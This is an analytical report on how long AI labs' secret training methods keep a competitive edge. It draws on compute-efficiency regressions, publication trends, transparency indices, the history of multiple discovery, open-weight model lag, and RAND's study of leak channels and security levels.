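### What else the developer effect includes

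According to the table, Microsoft used compute 26 times as efficiently as DeepSeek. That seems inconsistent with DeepSeek coming close to OpenAI's results on far less training compute. Overcounting DeepSeek's compute probably explains part of the discrepancy. Another cause is that Microsoft's small Phi models learned heavily from synthetic text, meaning text written by other AI models. Phi's total excludes the compute used to train those other models, so the regression overstates Microsoft's efficiency.

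Nvidia's Minitron 4B is an even clearer case. Nvidia made it by cutting down its own 15-billion-parameter model and then distilling the original into the smaller one. Mertens and colleagues list Minitron's training compute as 10<sup>21.4</sup> operations, which is far too few to include training the larger model. Yet they use Minitron as the end point for their finding that the compute major developers need to score 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold.

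Mertens and colleagues say that their "secret sauce" includes teacher models, good datasets and engineering skill as well as secret techniques. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* similarly argues that, in estimates for the whole field, "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for everything left over after compute. Separating these sources matters for judging how long a lead will last. A lab that trains good small models because it owns a huge teacher model has an advantage in compute, and a rival with enough chips could build a teacher too.

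The developer gap also changes with model size. When Mertens and colleagues refitted their equation to only the major developers' models with above-median compute, Microsoft's advantage over DeepSeek shrank from 26 times to 1.3 times. The slope also changed, to 0.47 for these larger models and 1.10 for the smaller ones, so a developer effect of 0.5 is equivalent to 12 times the compute among the larger models but only 3 times among the smaller ones. Part of the difference may arise because some methods help more at larger scales, as Gundlach and colleagues found, which a single multiplier can't represent.

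### Labs choose how much compute to use

*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) identifies a problem that better compute figures wouldn't fix. The note criticises the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, but its argument applies to almost any estimate based on data from existing models. Labs test their methods in small experiments before deciding how large a training run to pay for. If labs with better methods also tend to use more training data, the estimate attributes to scale some of the gains that came from methods. If a lab with better methods decides that it can win with a smaller run, the estimate attributes too little to scale.

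Estimates of progress can be far off. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year appeared as 16.5% when better methods tended to be used with larger datasets, and as 93% when they tended to be used with smaller ones. There is also some evidence of bias from outside the simulations. In experiments that hold methods fixed, a model's error falls with training data at an exponent of about 0.37, while the 2024 study's equation gives about 0.04. Whitfill's first guess is that the study overstates progress about ninefold, though the results could differ for many other reasons.

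A developer term removes some of this bias, because it absorbs any difference between labs that stays constant over time. But a lab may also save its biggest runs for the recipes that did best in its small tests. The estimated effect of compute would then include some of the effect of better recipes, and the developer term couldn't correct this.

### New breakthroughs and reasoning models

The method estimates a single effect for each developer over the whole period, so the estimate is slow to reflect a breakthrough. Suppose a lab releases ten models and, just before the last, discovers a technique worth ten times the compute. Spread over all ten models, the discovery raises the developer effect by only 0.079, equivalent to about 1.3 times the compute. Most of the gain ends up in the last model's individual term, where it looks the same as luck or careful tuning.

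The main results leave out the biggest breakthrough of the period, reasoning models. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten of them, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no data on the compute such models use while answering. Adding these models back left the Shapley split unchanged but made frontier progress appear less dependent on scale. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes reasoning models as an improvement as big as the transformer on some benchmarks. OpenAI had this advantage to itself for a few months, which is the sort of lead an analyst would want to detect.

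The pattern at the frontier also changed soon after the data ended in March 2025. OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-5, used less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5 did. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains that OpenAI had focused on post-training a smaller model. OpenAI probably still used more compute in total, because it used more for experiments.

### Newer ways of measuring the gap

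MMLU-Pro is a single test, and the best models already score near its maximum. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) instead combines 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one scale of capability. Epoch AI uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index. To separate the effect of compute from that of methods, the paper examines three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, Meta used one training recipe at several sizes, so differences in methods shouldn't distort the estimated effect of compute much. The paper models capability as *k* ln(*C*) + *b*, where *C* is compute and *b* is the quality of a model's methods and data, and finds an average *k* of 0.168.

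GPT-5, at a high reasoning setting, scores 2.65 on this scale and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09. If the two had used equal training compute, the difference of 0.56 would be equivalent to multiplying compute by *e*<sup>0.56/0.168</sup>, or 28, and GPT-5 actually used less. Some of this gain comes from letting the model think for longer when it answers. Even so, OpenAI's efficiency seems to have changed too much within six months for a constant developer effect to capture. The multiple is very uncertain, because *k* ranges from 0.12 to 0.20 across the three generations, which gives multiples from 16 to more than 100. The same uncertainty affects the team's estimate of progress across the field, which is 6 times a year, with a range from 1 to 50.

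Differences between developers can also look like progress over time. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, estimated gains of 16 to 60 times a year using models from 2023 to 2025. A reader commented that the result depended mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, which many people think made up for poor methods with huge amounts of compute. When a more efficient lab later matches such a model using less compute, the whole field appears to have improved. Epoch AI also suspects that Grok 3 was inefficient for its size, yet xAI has the highest developer effect of the three closed labs in the table, which is another reason to put little weight on those three rows.

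The ranking of labs also depends on the test. In the *Rosetta Stone* data, Anthropic's Claude models scored higher on a coding benchmark, and lower on one that uses images, than their overall capability predicted. Google's Gemini models showed the reverse. GPT-4.5 had the top MMLU-Pro score in the regression, but Josh You of Epoch AI says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI considered it worse at coding than a smaller Claude model. Rankings still differed by test in September 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the Epoch Capabilities Index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. A regression on coding scores might therefore give Anthropic a much larger developer effect than a regression on MMLU-Pro scores.

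In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) use about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026 and six benchmarks to estimate a score near the top of the range at each level of pretraining compute. The regression by Mertens and colleagues estimates an average instead. A lab that repeatedly beats the near-top score on several kinds of test probably has something its rivals lack. But to make this comparison, an outsider needs a decent estimate of the lab's training compute, which the labs most likely to be hiding a method seldom publish.

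## Finding out which methods labs withhold

AI companies used to publish most of their methods. According to Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances*, big technology companies spent about a decade luring academics with higher pay and a promise that they could keep publishing, and university researchers built on the results. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, the leading companies began asking employees to keep their work secret and, in some cases, stop publishing papers.

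### How open publication ended

The clearest break with open publication came in March 2023 with GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) discloses that the model is a transformer, that its training data was partly public and partly licensed, and that OpenAI then used human feedback to improve it. The report omits the model's size and other design details, the hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Outsiders can't tell how much each reason counted, since both lead to the same omissions.

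Google DeepMind kept publishing for longer. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, reported that the company had tightened its publication rules, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a DeepMind researcher from the Financial Times article: "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now". ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that some papers are never published.

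In the earlier example, a six-month delay gave the lab a 1.7-fold advantage in efficiency. But an embargo only controls when the paper appears, and a rival may find the method sooner or hear about it from someone who has left the lab.

DeepMind's unpublished papers also aren't all about methods. Researchers told the Financial Times that the company had held back work showing Google's models performing worse and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. A paper that DeepMind blocked may therefore contain an embarrassing test result rather than a valuable method.

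### Counting papers

The labs still publish a fair amount of safety research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written by staff of five AI companies and six American universities. It splits credit for each paper by the institutions' share of its authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half a paper for OpenAI. A language model helped sort the papers by topic. Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. The companies increasingly concentrated on testing models before release and on alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend).

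Labs can still reveal useful methods in their safety papers. Human-feedback training, for example, is a form of alignment research, and it also made language models much better products. An analyst looking for a lab's methods should therefore read its safety papers too.

Strauss and colleagues credit Google DeepMind with 969 papers, OpenAI with 64 and Anthropic with 62. These totals are a poor measure of relative openness, partly because DeepMind's includes the rest of Google. The trend may be more informative. Publication seems to have fallen across the board between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at DeepMind. The researchers suggest that DeepMind may have held papers back for competitive reasons, but that its change from a pure research lab to the developer of Google's Gemini models probably contributed too.

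A six-month embargo can't by itself explain a lasting fall in published papers. If a lab writes 100 strategic papers a year and starts delaying each by six months, it publishes about 50 fewer in the first year, then returns to 100 a year. If the count stays low, the lab must be blocking papers, writing fewer or publishing results in some other form.

Gaps in the data can also look like secrecy. OpenAlex, the public database behind most of the count, contains no papers from Anthropic, so an analyst who relied on it alone would conclude that Anthropic publishes nothing. Strauss and colleagues collected Anthropic's and OpenAI's papers from the companies' websites instead, but didn't do the same for Meta. They also appear to have missed the main version of an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions. Its 13,000 citations would have raised OpenAI's total by nearly three-quarters.

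Paper counts have become harder to interpret since then because AI can write papers. IBTimes UK's *Fields Medallist Says OpenAI's 700 AI-Generated Maths Papers Have 'Annihilated' His Research* (2026) reports that OpenAI released 700 AI-generated mathematics papers in October 2026. That is about eleven times OpenAI's total in the earlier count, but a proof of a theorem may reveal nothing about how OpenAI trained the model that found it. Strauss and colleagues treated all research on OpenAI's website as generative AI research, so anyone repeating their count would need to change that rule.

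The same month, arXiv, the preprint server where AI researchers post much of their work, limited each submitter to two papers a month in response to a surge in submissions. A lab's paper count could now fall because its most prolific submitters reach the limit, or stay the same because their co-authors submit the papers instead. Comparisons between 2026 and earlier years therefore need to allow for both AI-written papers and the new limit.

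### Scoring what companies disclose

A more direct approach is to list what a company could reveal and check which items it does reveal. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers wrote the other six, including Anthropic's, from public documents. Two people scored each indicator separately, agreeing 89% of the time, and the companies could then dispute the results. The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

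The total is a poor guide to hidden methods because many indicators cover things like usage policies. Only three directly cover training methods: the stages of training, the objective at each stage and the code. Three more cover how the company processes its data. The results by subject are more useful, and the table gives them as the percentage of indicators that five developers satisfied.

| Subject (number of indicators) | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | DeepSeek | Meta | Average of all 13 |
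|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How it acquires data (12) | 8% | 25% | 33% | 17% | 33% | 31% |
| Compute (9) | 0% | 0% | 11% | 44% | 22% | 26% |
| The model itself, such as its size and design (4) | 0% | 25% | 0% | 75% | 75% | 38% |
| Risks (5) | 60% | 60% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 32% |
| Safeguards in the model (5) | 80% | 80% | 40% | 20% | 0% | 37% |

OpenAI and Anthropic disclose much more about risks and safeguards than about how they build their models. DeepSeek and Meta do the reverse, partly because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can see its size and design. Wan and colleagues also found that the developers of the models thought to have used the most compute disclose the least about their compute use.

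The average score fell from 58 in 2024, but that doesn't show how much more secretive the industry became, because the researchers introduced 55 new indicators, made some old ones stricter and left only nine unchanged. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also records that 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% the year before. The three indicators on training methods changed little, so they allow a fairer comparison. About half the companies now disclose their training stages and objectives, fewer than in earlier editions.

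Companies may withhold information for reasons other than protecting a valuable method. Wan and colleagues point out that copyright lawsuits discourage developers from describing their training data, and Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. A lab that doesn't describe its data may be protecting an excellent way of selecting it, or it may be following legal advice.

Researchers can also overlook what a company has published. Scores rose by almost ten points on average after the companies responded. For the six companies that submitted no report, an AI agent found relevant information that the human researchers had missed on about 13 indicators per company. But it found almost nothing more about data, compute or training methods, so it is more likely that the companies really hadn't published that information.

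The index is also too old to show whether a lab has recently become more or less open. Its latest edition came out in December 2025 and covers flagship models selected that May, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4.

### Inferring methods from public evidence

Technical reports on open-weight models help an analyst rule out methods that are already public, and Barnett's list of 36 innovations is a useful starting point. If a closed lab does well for its compute, it may have something missing from such a list, or it may just use the listed methods better.

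These reports reveal least about data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. This gap is serious if, as Epoch AI argues, better data has driven much of the recent progress. Preparing data can also take more money than the final training run. IBM told Wan and colleagues that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million, including $4 million for processing data and $2 million for the final pretraining run. A frontier lab's budget may look different. Full disclosure is possible, and Mozilla mentions a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code.

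When closed labs release a new model, they usually publish a system card describing its abilities, risks and safeguards. The card may show what the lab was working on, but seldom the methods it used. Of the 13 companies in the index, 12 publish test results for their models' capabilities, but only seven list the capabilities they specifically trained for. An analyst who learns that a lab trained its model for long coding tasks still doesn't know what data or training signal the lab used.

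Some outsiders have tried to calculate what a lab left out. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) attempts this for GPT-4 using scaling laws, which relate a model's size to the amount of text needed to train it. One set of assumptions implied about 28 trillion tokens, twenty times the largest training dataset anyone had reported. Assuming a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network works on each token, gave a more plausible 2 trillion tokens and about 1.1 trillion parameters. The token estimates differ 14-fold because of a design choice that OpenAI had kept secret.

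The speed of a service also gives clues about the model behind it. A server normally has to read every parameter the model uses from memory before it can produce the next token. Suppose it reads 20 trillion bytes a second and produces 100 tokens a second for one user. It can read at most 200 billion bytes per token, so if each parameter takes one byte, the model uses no more than 200 billion parameters for each token.

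That limit depends on how the lab runs the model. If the lab stores each parameter in half a byte, the limit doubles to 400 billion. If it also uses speculative decoding, and the large model approves three drafted tokens at each reading, the limit rises to 1.2 trillion. The analyst also has to guess the size of the server, and therefore can't tell from speed alone whether a fast service has a small model or a good inference method. Among the companies in the index, only IBM and Writer publish speed figures for a specified task on specified hardware.

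Price is even harder to interpret, since a lab can cut it by using a smaller model, buying cheaper chips or selling at a loss. In September 2026 Mozilla reported that the best open model scored three points below the closed leader on a capability index and was priced at 60% as much. The closed lab's higher price could reflect a model that costs more to run or just a larger profit margin.

Patents are more explicit, because an applicant has to explain an invention well enough for others in the field to reproduce it. That gives a lab a good reason not to patent a method it can keep secret. Patents also tend to arrive late, since patent offices usually publish applications 18 months after filing. If methods become three times as efficient each year, they improve about fivefold in that time. And companies patent ideas they never use, so a patent doesn't prove that a lab's current models use the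 method.

### When researchers stop publishing on a topic

An analyst can also look for topics on which a lab's researchers have stopped publishing. The researchers may have found something valuable, but they may also have reached a dead end or become too busy with a product.

The strength of this evidence depends on how often researchers stop publishing for reasons other than secrecy. Suppose a lab has a valuable secret method in 10 of its 100 research topics, and its researchers stop publishing on 8 of those 10 and on 27 of the other 90. A topic they have stopped publishing on then has a 23% chance (8 out of 35) of involving a secret method. If the lab moves many of its researchers to product work, and they stop publishing on 54 of the other 90 topics instead of 27, the chance falls to 13% (8 out of 62). DeepMind's general decline in publishing therefore makes its silence on any single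 topic weaker evidence of a secret method.

Comparing publication records can help explain why a lab has stopped publishing on a topic. If university researchers drop the topic too, it was probably a dead end. If the lab goes quiet on almost everything, it has probably changed its priorities or its publication rules. The most suspicious case is a lab that stops publishing on one topic but keeps publishing on others, especially if outside researchers are still getting good results on the dropped topic. Even then, the lab may only be waiting for an embargo to end.

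The methods a lab publishes may not be the ones it currently uses. It may release a paper because it has found a better method and no longer needs the old one. Under DeepMind's embargo, a strategic paper that appears in October describes what the lab knew in April at the latest.

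## Estimating how long a secret method stays unique

A lab's secret method can stop being unique because staff leak it, spies steal it, or a rival rediscovers it independently. Better security can help prevent leaks and theft, but not rediscovery.

### Why independent discovery is common

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 discoveries and inventions that more than one person had made independently. They searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901, according to Kevin Kelly's *Progression of the Inevitable*. At least six men, for example, claimed to have invented the electric railway. Ogburn and Thomas thought this unsurprising, because once railways and electric motors existed, somebody was bound to combine them. The legal scholar Mark Lemley similarly argues in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that two or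 more teams arrived at almost every significant new technology at about the same time.

The sociologist Robert K. Merton generalized from such lists. In a 1961 paper, quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he argued that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", including those that only one person seems to have made. One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century scientist who left many of his results unpublished. Others later made the same discoveries without knowing about his.

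In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) added that a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators work on the problem. Frontier labs seem to meet these conditions. They read the same papers, buy similar chips and run into the same obstacles, so a method one lab finds is probably within reach of the others.

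But Merton also warned that historical records seldom show how many people tried to solve a problem and failed, so nobody knows how many searchers it takes to make a discovery likely. If each rival has a 20% chance per year of finding a lab's secret method, the chance that at least one finds it within a year is 67% with five rivals looking and 36% with two. Few labs can look for a method whose value shows only in very large experiments, so such a method should stay unique for longer.

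Researchers can rediscover each other's results even under strict secrecy. Kelly describes the physicist Spencer Weart's study of nuclear teams that worked in isolation during the Second World War. Six teams in four countries found the same formula for working out whether a chain reaction would keep going. Four mostly ignored it as mere theory, and only two used it in their experiments. An AI lab could also independently discover a rival's secret method but fail to see its value, leaving the rival's advantage intact.

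Historical lists may understate how often people would rediscover a secret, because scientists often stop working on a problem when someone else publishes a result. The mathematician Jacques Hadamard wrote that he sometimes dropped a set of questions after seeing that other authors were pursuing them. When a lab keeps its method secret, its rivals don't have that reason to stop.

Some discoveries also have far more independent discoverers than others. The psychologist Dean Simonton combined several lists into 1,546 cases and found that the number of discoverers followed a Poisson distribution, which rare random events produce. *Is Science Inevitable?* (2025) examined more than 40 million journal articles and found more cases of many people making the same discovery than a Poisson distribution predicts. It counted papers as versions of one discovery if they independently displaced the same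 earlier reference, a looser test than a historian would apply. If AI methods follow the pattern in the 2025 paper, several labs may find some methods almost at once, while other methods may go years without a second discoverer.

### How quickly industrial secrets spread

In *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), the economist Edwin Mansfield reported data from 100 American firms. Rivals generally knew about a firm's decision to develop something within 12 to 18 months. They generally had detailed information about how a new product or process worked within about a year.

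Mansfield's figures cover leaks of every kind, so rediscovery alone would presumably take longer. They also measure when rivals had the information, and a rival may need many more months to put it to use. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* used citations instead and found much longer delays. The most common lag between firms averaged 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. Citations appear well after the information spreads, though, because a researcher has to learn about the work, build on it and then publish.

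Patent disputes suggest shorter times. In one study that Kelly cites, both sides could prove they had a working model within six months of each other in 45% of disputes, and within a year in 70%. But inventors are most likely to argue about who came first when they finished close together, so the sample leaves out most of the long gaps.

A year is a reasonable first guess for an AI method, but the evidence behind it comes from slower industries.

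### How long AI methods have lasted

Ideally, the estimate would start from the date a lab first used a method. Outsiders often know only when the lab released or announced something, and the table shows how much the choice of starting date changes the estimate.

| Case | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Release | Academics come close to reproducing it, 2021 | Within 7 months |
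| Reasoning models | Reports of Q*, November 2023 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 14 months |
| Reasoning models | Release of o1, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 months |
| Reasoning models | Announcement of o1, September 2024 | Anthropic's internal version (rumoured) | 2 weeks |
| Compute-optimal scaling | OpenAI's rule, January 2020 | DeepMind's correction, March 2022 | 26 months |
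| Claude Fable 5.1 | Release, September 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro matches its score, November 2026 | 64 days |

AlphaFold 2 is a DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, knowing the outline of DeepMind's design but not the exact architecture or training innovations. The team trained it for four weeks on 64 Nvidia V100 chips, a tiny amount of computing by frontier standards. On one measure of accuracy, RoseTTAFold scored about 80% and AlphaFold 2 scored 90%.

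The missing ten points may have come from details DeepMind had not yet disclosed. If so, academics rediscovered the main idea within months, while the details stayed unique for longer. Nobody can tell how much longer, because DeepMind published its own paper on the same day as the RoseTTAFold paper.

For reasoning models, estimates of how long the method stayed unique to OpenAI range from two weeks to 14 months. The 14-month figure counts from November 2023, when news reports described an OpenAI project called Q*, which appears to have been an early version of the work behind o1. OpenAI may have had the method before those reports, or Q* may have lacked important parts of it. The two-week figure is word of mouth, repeated by Epoch AI. If it is right, Anthropic probably had most of the method already.

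The rumour seems to conflict with nostalgebraist's suggestion that Anthropic got the full benefit of this kind of training only in late 2025. Both could be true, since a lab might reproduce the basic technique in weeks and then take a year to learn to use it well. The later date is probably the better estimate of when OpenAI's advantage ended, because a rival with a rough copy of a method still has a weaker model.

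In the scaling case, a published mistake stood for two years, from OpenAI's 2020 rule for dividing up training compute to DeepMind's Chinchilla correction. A lab that noticed the mistake in 2020 could have trained more efficient models while its rivals followed the published rule. Outsiders don't know whether any lab did, or how long DeepMind had the answer before publishing it. Still, rivals are unlikely to look for a method they think they already have, so a secret correction to an accepted result may stay unique for an unusually long time.

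Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on a general capability index when Moonshot released its weights, 64 days after Fable 5.1 came out. Moonshot may have matched the score by rediscovering Anthropic's methods, using different ones or training on the outputs of stronger models, so the 64 days can't be treated as the lifetime of any particular secret.

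### Why a release shortens the search

Epoch AI compares a breakthrough release to the first four-minute mile. Once one lab has shown that something is possible, others are willing to put far more effort into it.

Suppose a rival has ten plausible approaches to a problem, only one of which works, and each takes three months to test. If it tests them one at a time in random order, it will need 16.5 months on average to find the right one. But a lab that doesn't know whether the problem has a solution might give up after three failures, and there is a 70% chance that the first three approaches will all fail. Now suppose another lab releases a product that solves the problem, and the product's behaviour rules out eight of the approaches. The average search falls to 4.5 months, and the rival has good reason to finish it because it knows a solution exists.

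The time a secret method stays unique has two parts. The first lasts until rivals see evidence that the method exists, and the second lasts until they reproduce it. For reasoning models, the first part lasted about ten months, counting from the Q* reports, and the second about four. A lab can lengthen the first part by keeping its best model for internal use. If a method only makes training cheaper, rivals may have little idea what to look for even after a public release.

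Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count reasoning models among the insights that outsiders easily notice, so the four-month gap between o1 and R1 is a poor guide to how long less visible methods stay unique.

### What inside information is worth

Another approach is to ask people who know some of the secrets. In 2026 Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, guessed that access to all the private information inside an AI company would be as useful to him as access to everything that would be public, or circulating as rumour, about 2.5 months in the future. His guess was similar to the median answer from the AI company staff he had asked.

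Shlegeris considered information about safety work, model capabilities and technical advances. He thought technical advances had historically been the least important of the three, partly because open-weight models were not far behind closed ones. He also suspected that labs had fewer important secrets than in the days of Chinchilla scaling and early reasoning models.

His estimate is useful because few outsiders talk to lab researchers as often as he does, but it measures how much the information would help him make AI safer, not how long a method stays unique. A method that halves training costs might be very valuable to a competitor while doing little for safety. His starting point also includes rumours that most outsiders never hear.

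The comparison is also uneven, because it sets inside access to one company against future news from all of them. Even if each of a company's secrets lasted a year, Shlegeris might value them no more than 2.5 months of news from the whole field. He also warned that the figure could grow if AI speeds up research, because a leading company might then feel less pressure to release its models.

### How far behind open-weight models are

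Many people judge the value of labs' secrets by how quickly open-weight models catch up. To measure the lag, Raschka takes an open-weight model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index and finds the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

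Part of the difference between Kimi's 93 days and its original 64 is the time since its release. An open-weight model's score stays the same after release, so the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. The lag is therefore shortest at launch. For several flagship models since 2024, the lag at launch was between two and six months, including 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 130 for DeepSeek-R1.

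Other measures mostly give similar results. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its capabilities index, and Mozilla gets 4.4 months from METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete. But *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison using 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. The longer figure may be more accurate, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, deliberately or by accident.

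None of these figures measures how long methods stay secret. Training time and a shortage of compute could keep developers of open-weight models a few months behind even if the leaders had no secrets.

Distillation has the opposite effect because it narrows the gap in capability without passing on the methods. It doesn't take much data. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models using about 4 billion tokens, and Epoch AI calculates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from conversations with Claude. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of training on Claude's outputs. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3.1 Pro this way, the company could be three months behind Anthropic in capability and much further behind in methods.

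Raschka points out that labs may also have reached the same scores earlier with private models. An analyst can't tell from a three-month lag whether the leader's methods are already common knowledge or rivals are copying its results without yet understanding how it got them. The lag is better evidence of how soon customers can get a comparable model elsewhere than of how long a method stays secret.

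### How an advantage can outlast its secrets

A general formula extends the earlier example of a lab that stays half a year of discoveries ahead. It is an illustration, and its numbers don't describe any real lab. Suppose a lab finds *n* methods a year, each of which multiplies its efficiency by *f* and stays both unique and useful for *L* years. At any moment the lab's stock of unshared methods consists of those it found in the last *L* years, which is *nL* methods. Its standing advantage is therefore

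*f*<sup>*nL*</sup>

If a lab finds six methods a year, and each makes it 1.2 times as efficient and stays unique for half a year, the lab has three unique methods at a time. Together they make it 1.2<sup>3</sup>, or about 1.7, times as efficient as its rivals. The lab finds a new method every two months, and by the time it finds the fourth, rivals have the first, so the number of unique methods stays at three. After ten years the lab has found 60 methods and rivals have 57 of them, but it's still about 1.7 times as efficient as they are.

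The result depends heavily on *L*. If the three estimates of *L* for reasoning models applied to every method, the advantage would be 1.04 times at two weeks, 1.4 times at four months and 3.6 times at 14 months. An analyst could therefore find that a lab's secrets are almost worthless or that they matter more than its chips, depending on the start and end dates used to measure *L*.

When the methods are equally valuable, *L* should be their mean lifetime, which can be very different from the median. Suppose that five of the six methods each year last about five weeks (0.1 years) and the sixth lasts two and a half years. The mean is still half a year, so the average stock is still three methods. An analyst who used the median of five weeks would estimate an advantage of only 1.1 times. Outsiders can easily make this mistake because they mostly hear about the secrets that ended quickly.

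However, more valuable methods may stay unique for less time. Simonton found that more prominent scientists made more discoveries that others also made independently, and Kelly attributes this to important problems attracting more people. If several labs pursue the biggest breakthroughs but overlook minor tricks, the simple formula overstates the advantage, because it assumes that large and small gains last equally long.

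A lab that is slightly more inventive than its competitor has a much smaller advantage than it would if it were the only inventive lab in the field. If a rival finds five equally useful methods a year and keeps each one secret for half a year, it has a stock of 2.5 methods that the first lab lacks. The first lab's net advantage is then 1.2<sup>0.5</sup>, or about 1.1 times.

Faster research changes the result only if some labs speed up more than others. If AI makes every lab twice as productive, the first lab finds 12 methods a year, but its rivals may rediscover each one in three months instead of six. Its stock of secret methods then stays at three and its advantage at 1.7 times. If only the first lab speeds up, its rivals still need six months to rediscover each method, so its stock doubles to six and its advantage rises to three times.

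## Tracing how methods leave a lab

A leak can end the advantage of a secret method long before a rival would have rediscovered it. Researchers talk, change employers and occasionally steal, and competitors can copy some of a model's abilities by training on its outputs, a technique called distillation. A researcher who changes jobs may bring a dozen methods and the skill to use them, while distillation transfers abilities without revealing the methods that produced them.

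### Conversation and carelessness

The most systematic study of leaks is the RAND report that supplied the definition of an algorithmic insight. Twenty experts took part, half at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and half remotely. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues listed 44 "attack vectors", or ways of obtaining a lab's methods without permission. They took 38 from an earlier RAND report on protecting model weights and added six, mainly because people can pass on an idea by talking about it. The experts judged how feasible each was for five classes of attacker, from an amateur with $1,000 to a state agency with a thousand specialists and $1 billion.

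The experts considered it highly feasible for every class of attacker, even amateurs, to exploit a lab's staff or its sloppy procedures. Attacks through the outside software that labs depend on also scored highly for every class. The experts gave the highest priority to human channels, including employees who let something slip in casual conversation or a conference talk. However, these are opinions about what could happen, and they don't show how often methods leak this way. Three of the experts specialised in human intelligence and only one in AI research.

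An idea is harder to guard than a model. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, fill a terabyte. A lab can keep that file on a few well-guarded servers and watch for unusually large transfers. A one-page description of the training method might take 3,000 bytes, about a three-hundred-millionth of the size. Copies of the idea are also scattered across the lab, and researchers have to discuss it to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues saw no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend, so a lab can't count on its most valuable secrets being easy to defend.

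The risk of a leak also depends on how many people know the secret. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner claimed that thousands of people across the labs had access to the most important secrets, although perhaps only dozens needed the details of any one breakthrough. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a one-in-a-thousand chance of revealing it in a given year. The chance that at least one person reveals it that year is then 86% if 2,000 people know it and 5% if only 50 do.

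The rumour that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within two weeks is a small example of this channel. If it is true, a fact about Anthropic's internal research reached an outside newsletter through gossip. But the rumour revealed only when the work was done, and a rival would have needed to know much more to reproduce it.

### What strict secrecy costs

RAND's main remedy is to divide secrets into compartments, so that each researcher knows only what their work requires. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five security levels, one for each class of attacker. The table gives examples of what each level would mean for researchers.

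| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Very little |
| 2 | A professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Teams share sensitive research only with those who need it |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Formal compartments, monitoring of staff, no personal devices for research |
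| 4 | A hundred specialists with a year and up to $10 million | Travel limits, review of publications, remote work only from approved places |
| 5 | A thousand specialists with several years and up to $1 billion | No remote work, nobody in more than one top compartment, housing on site |

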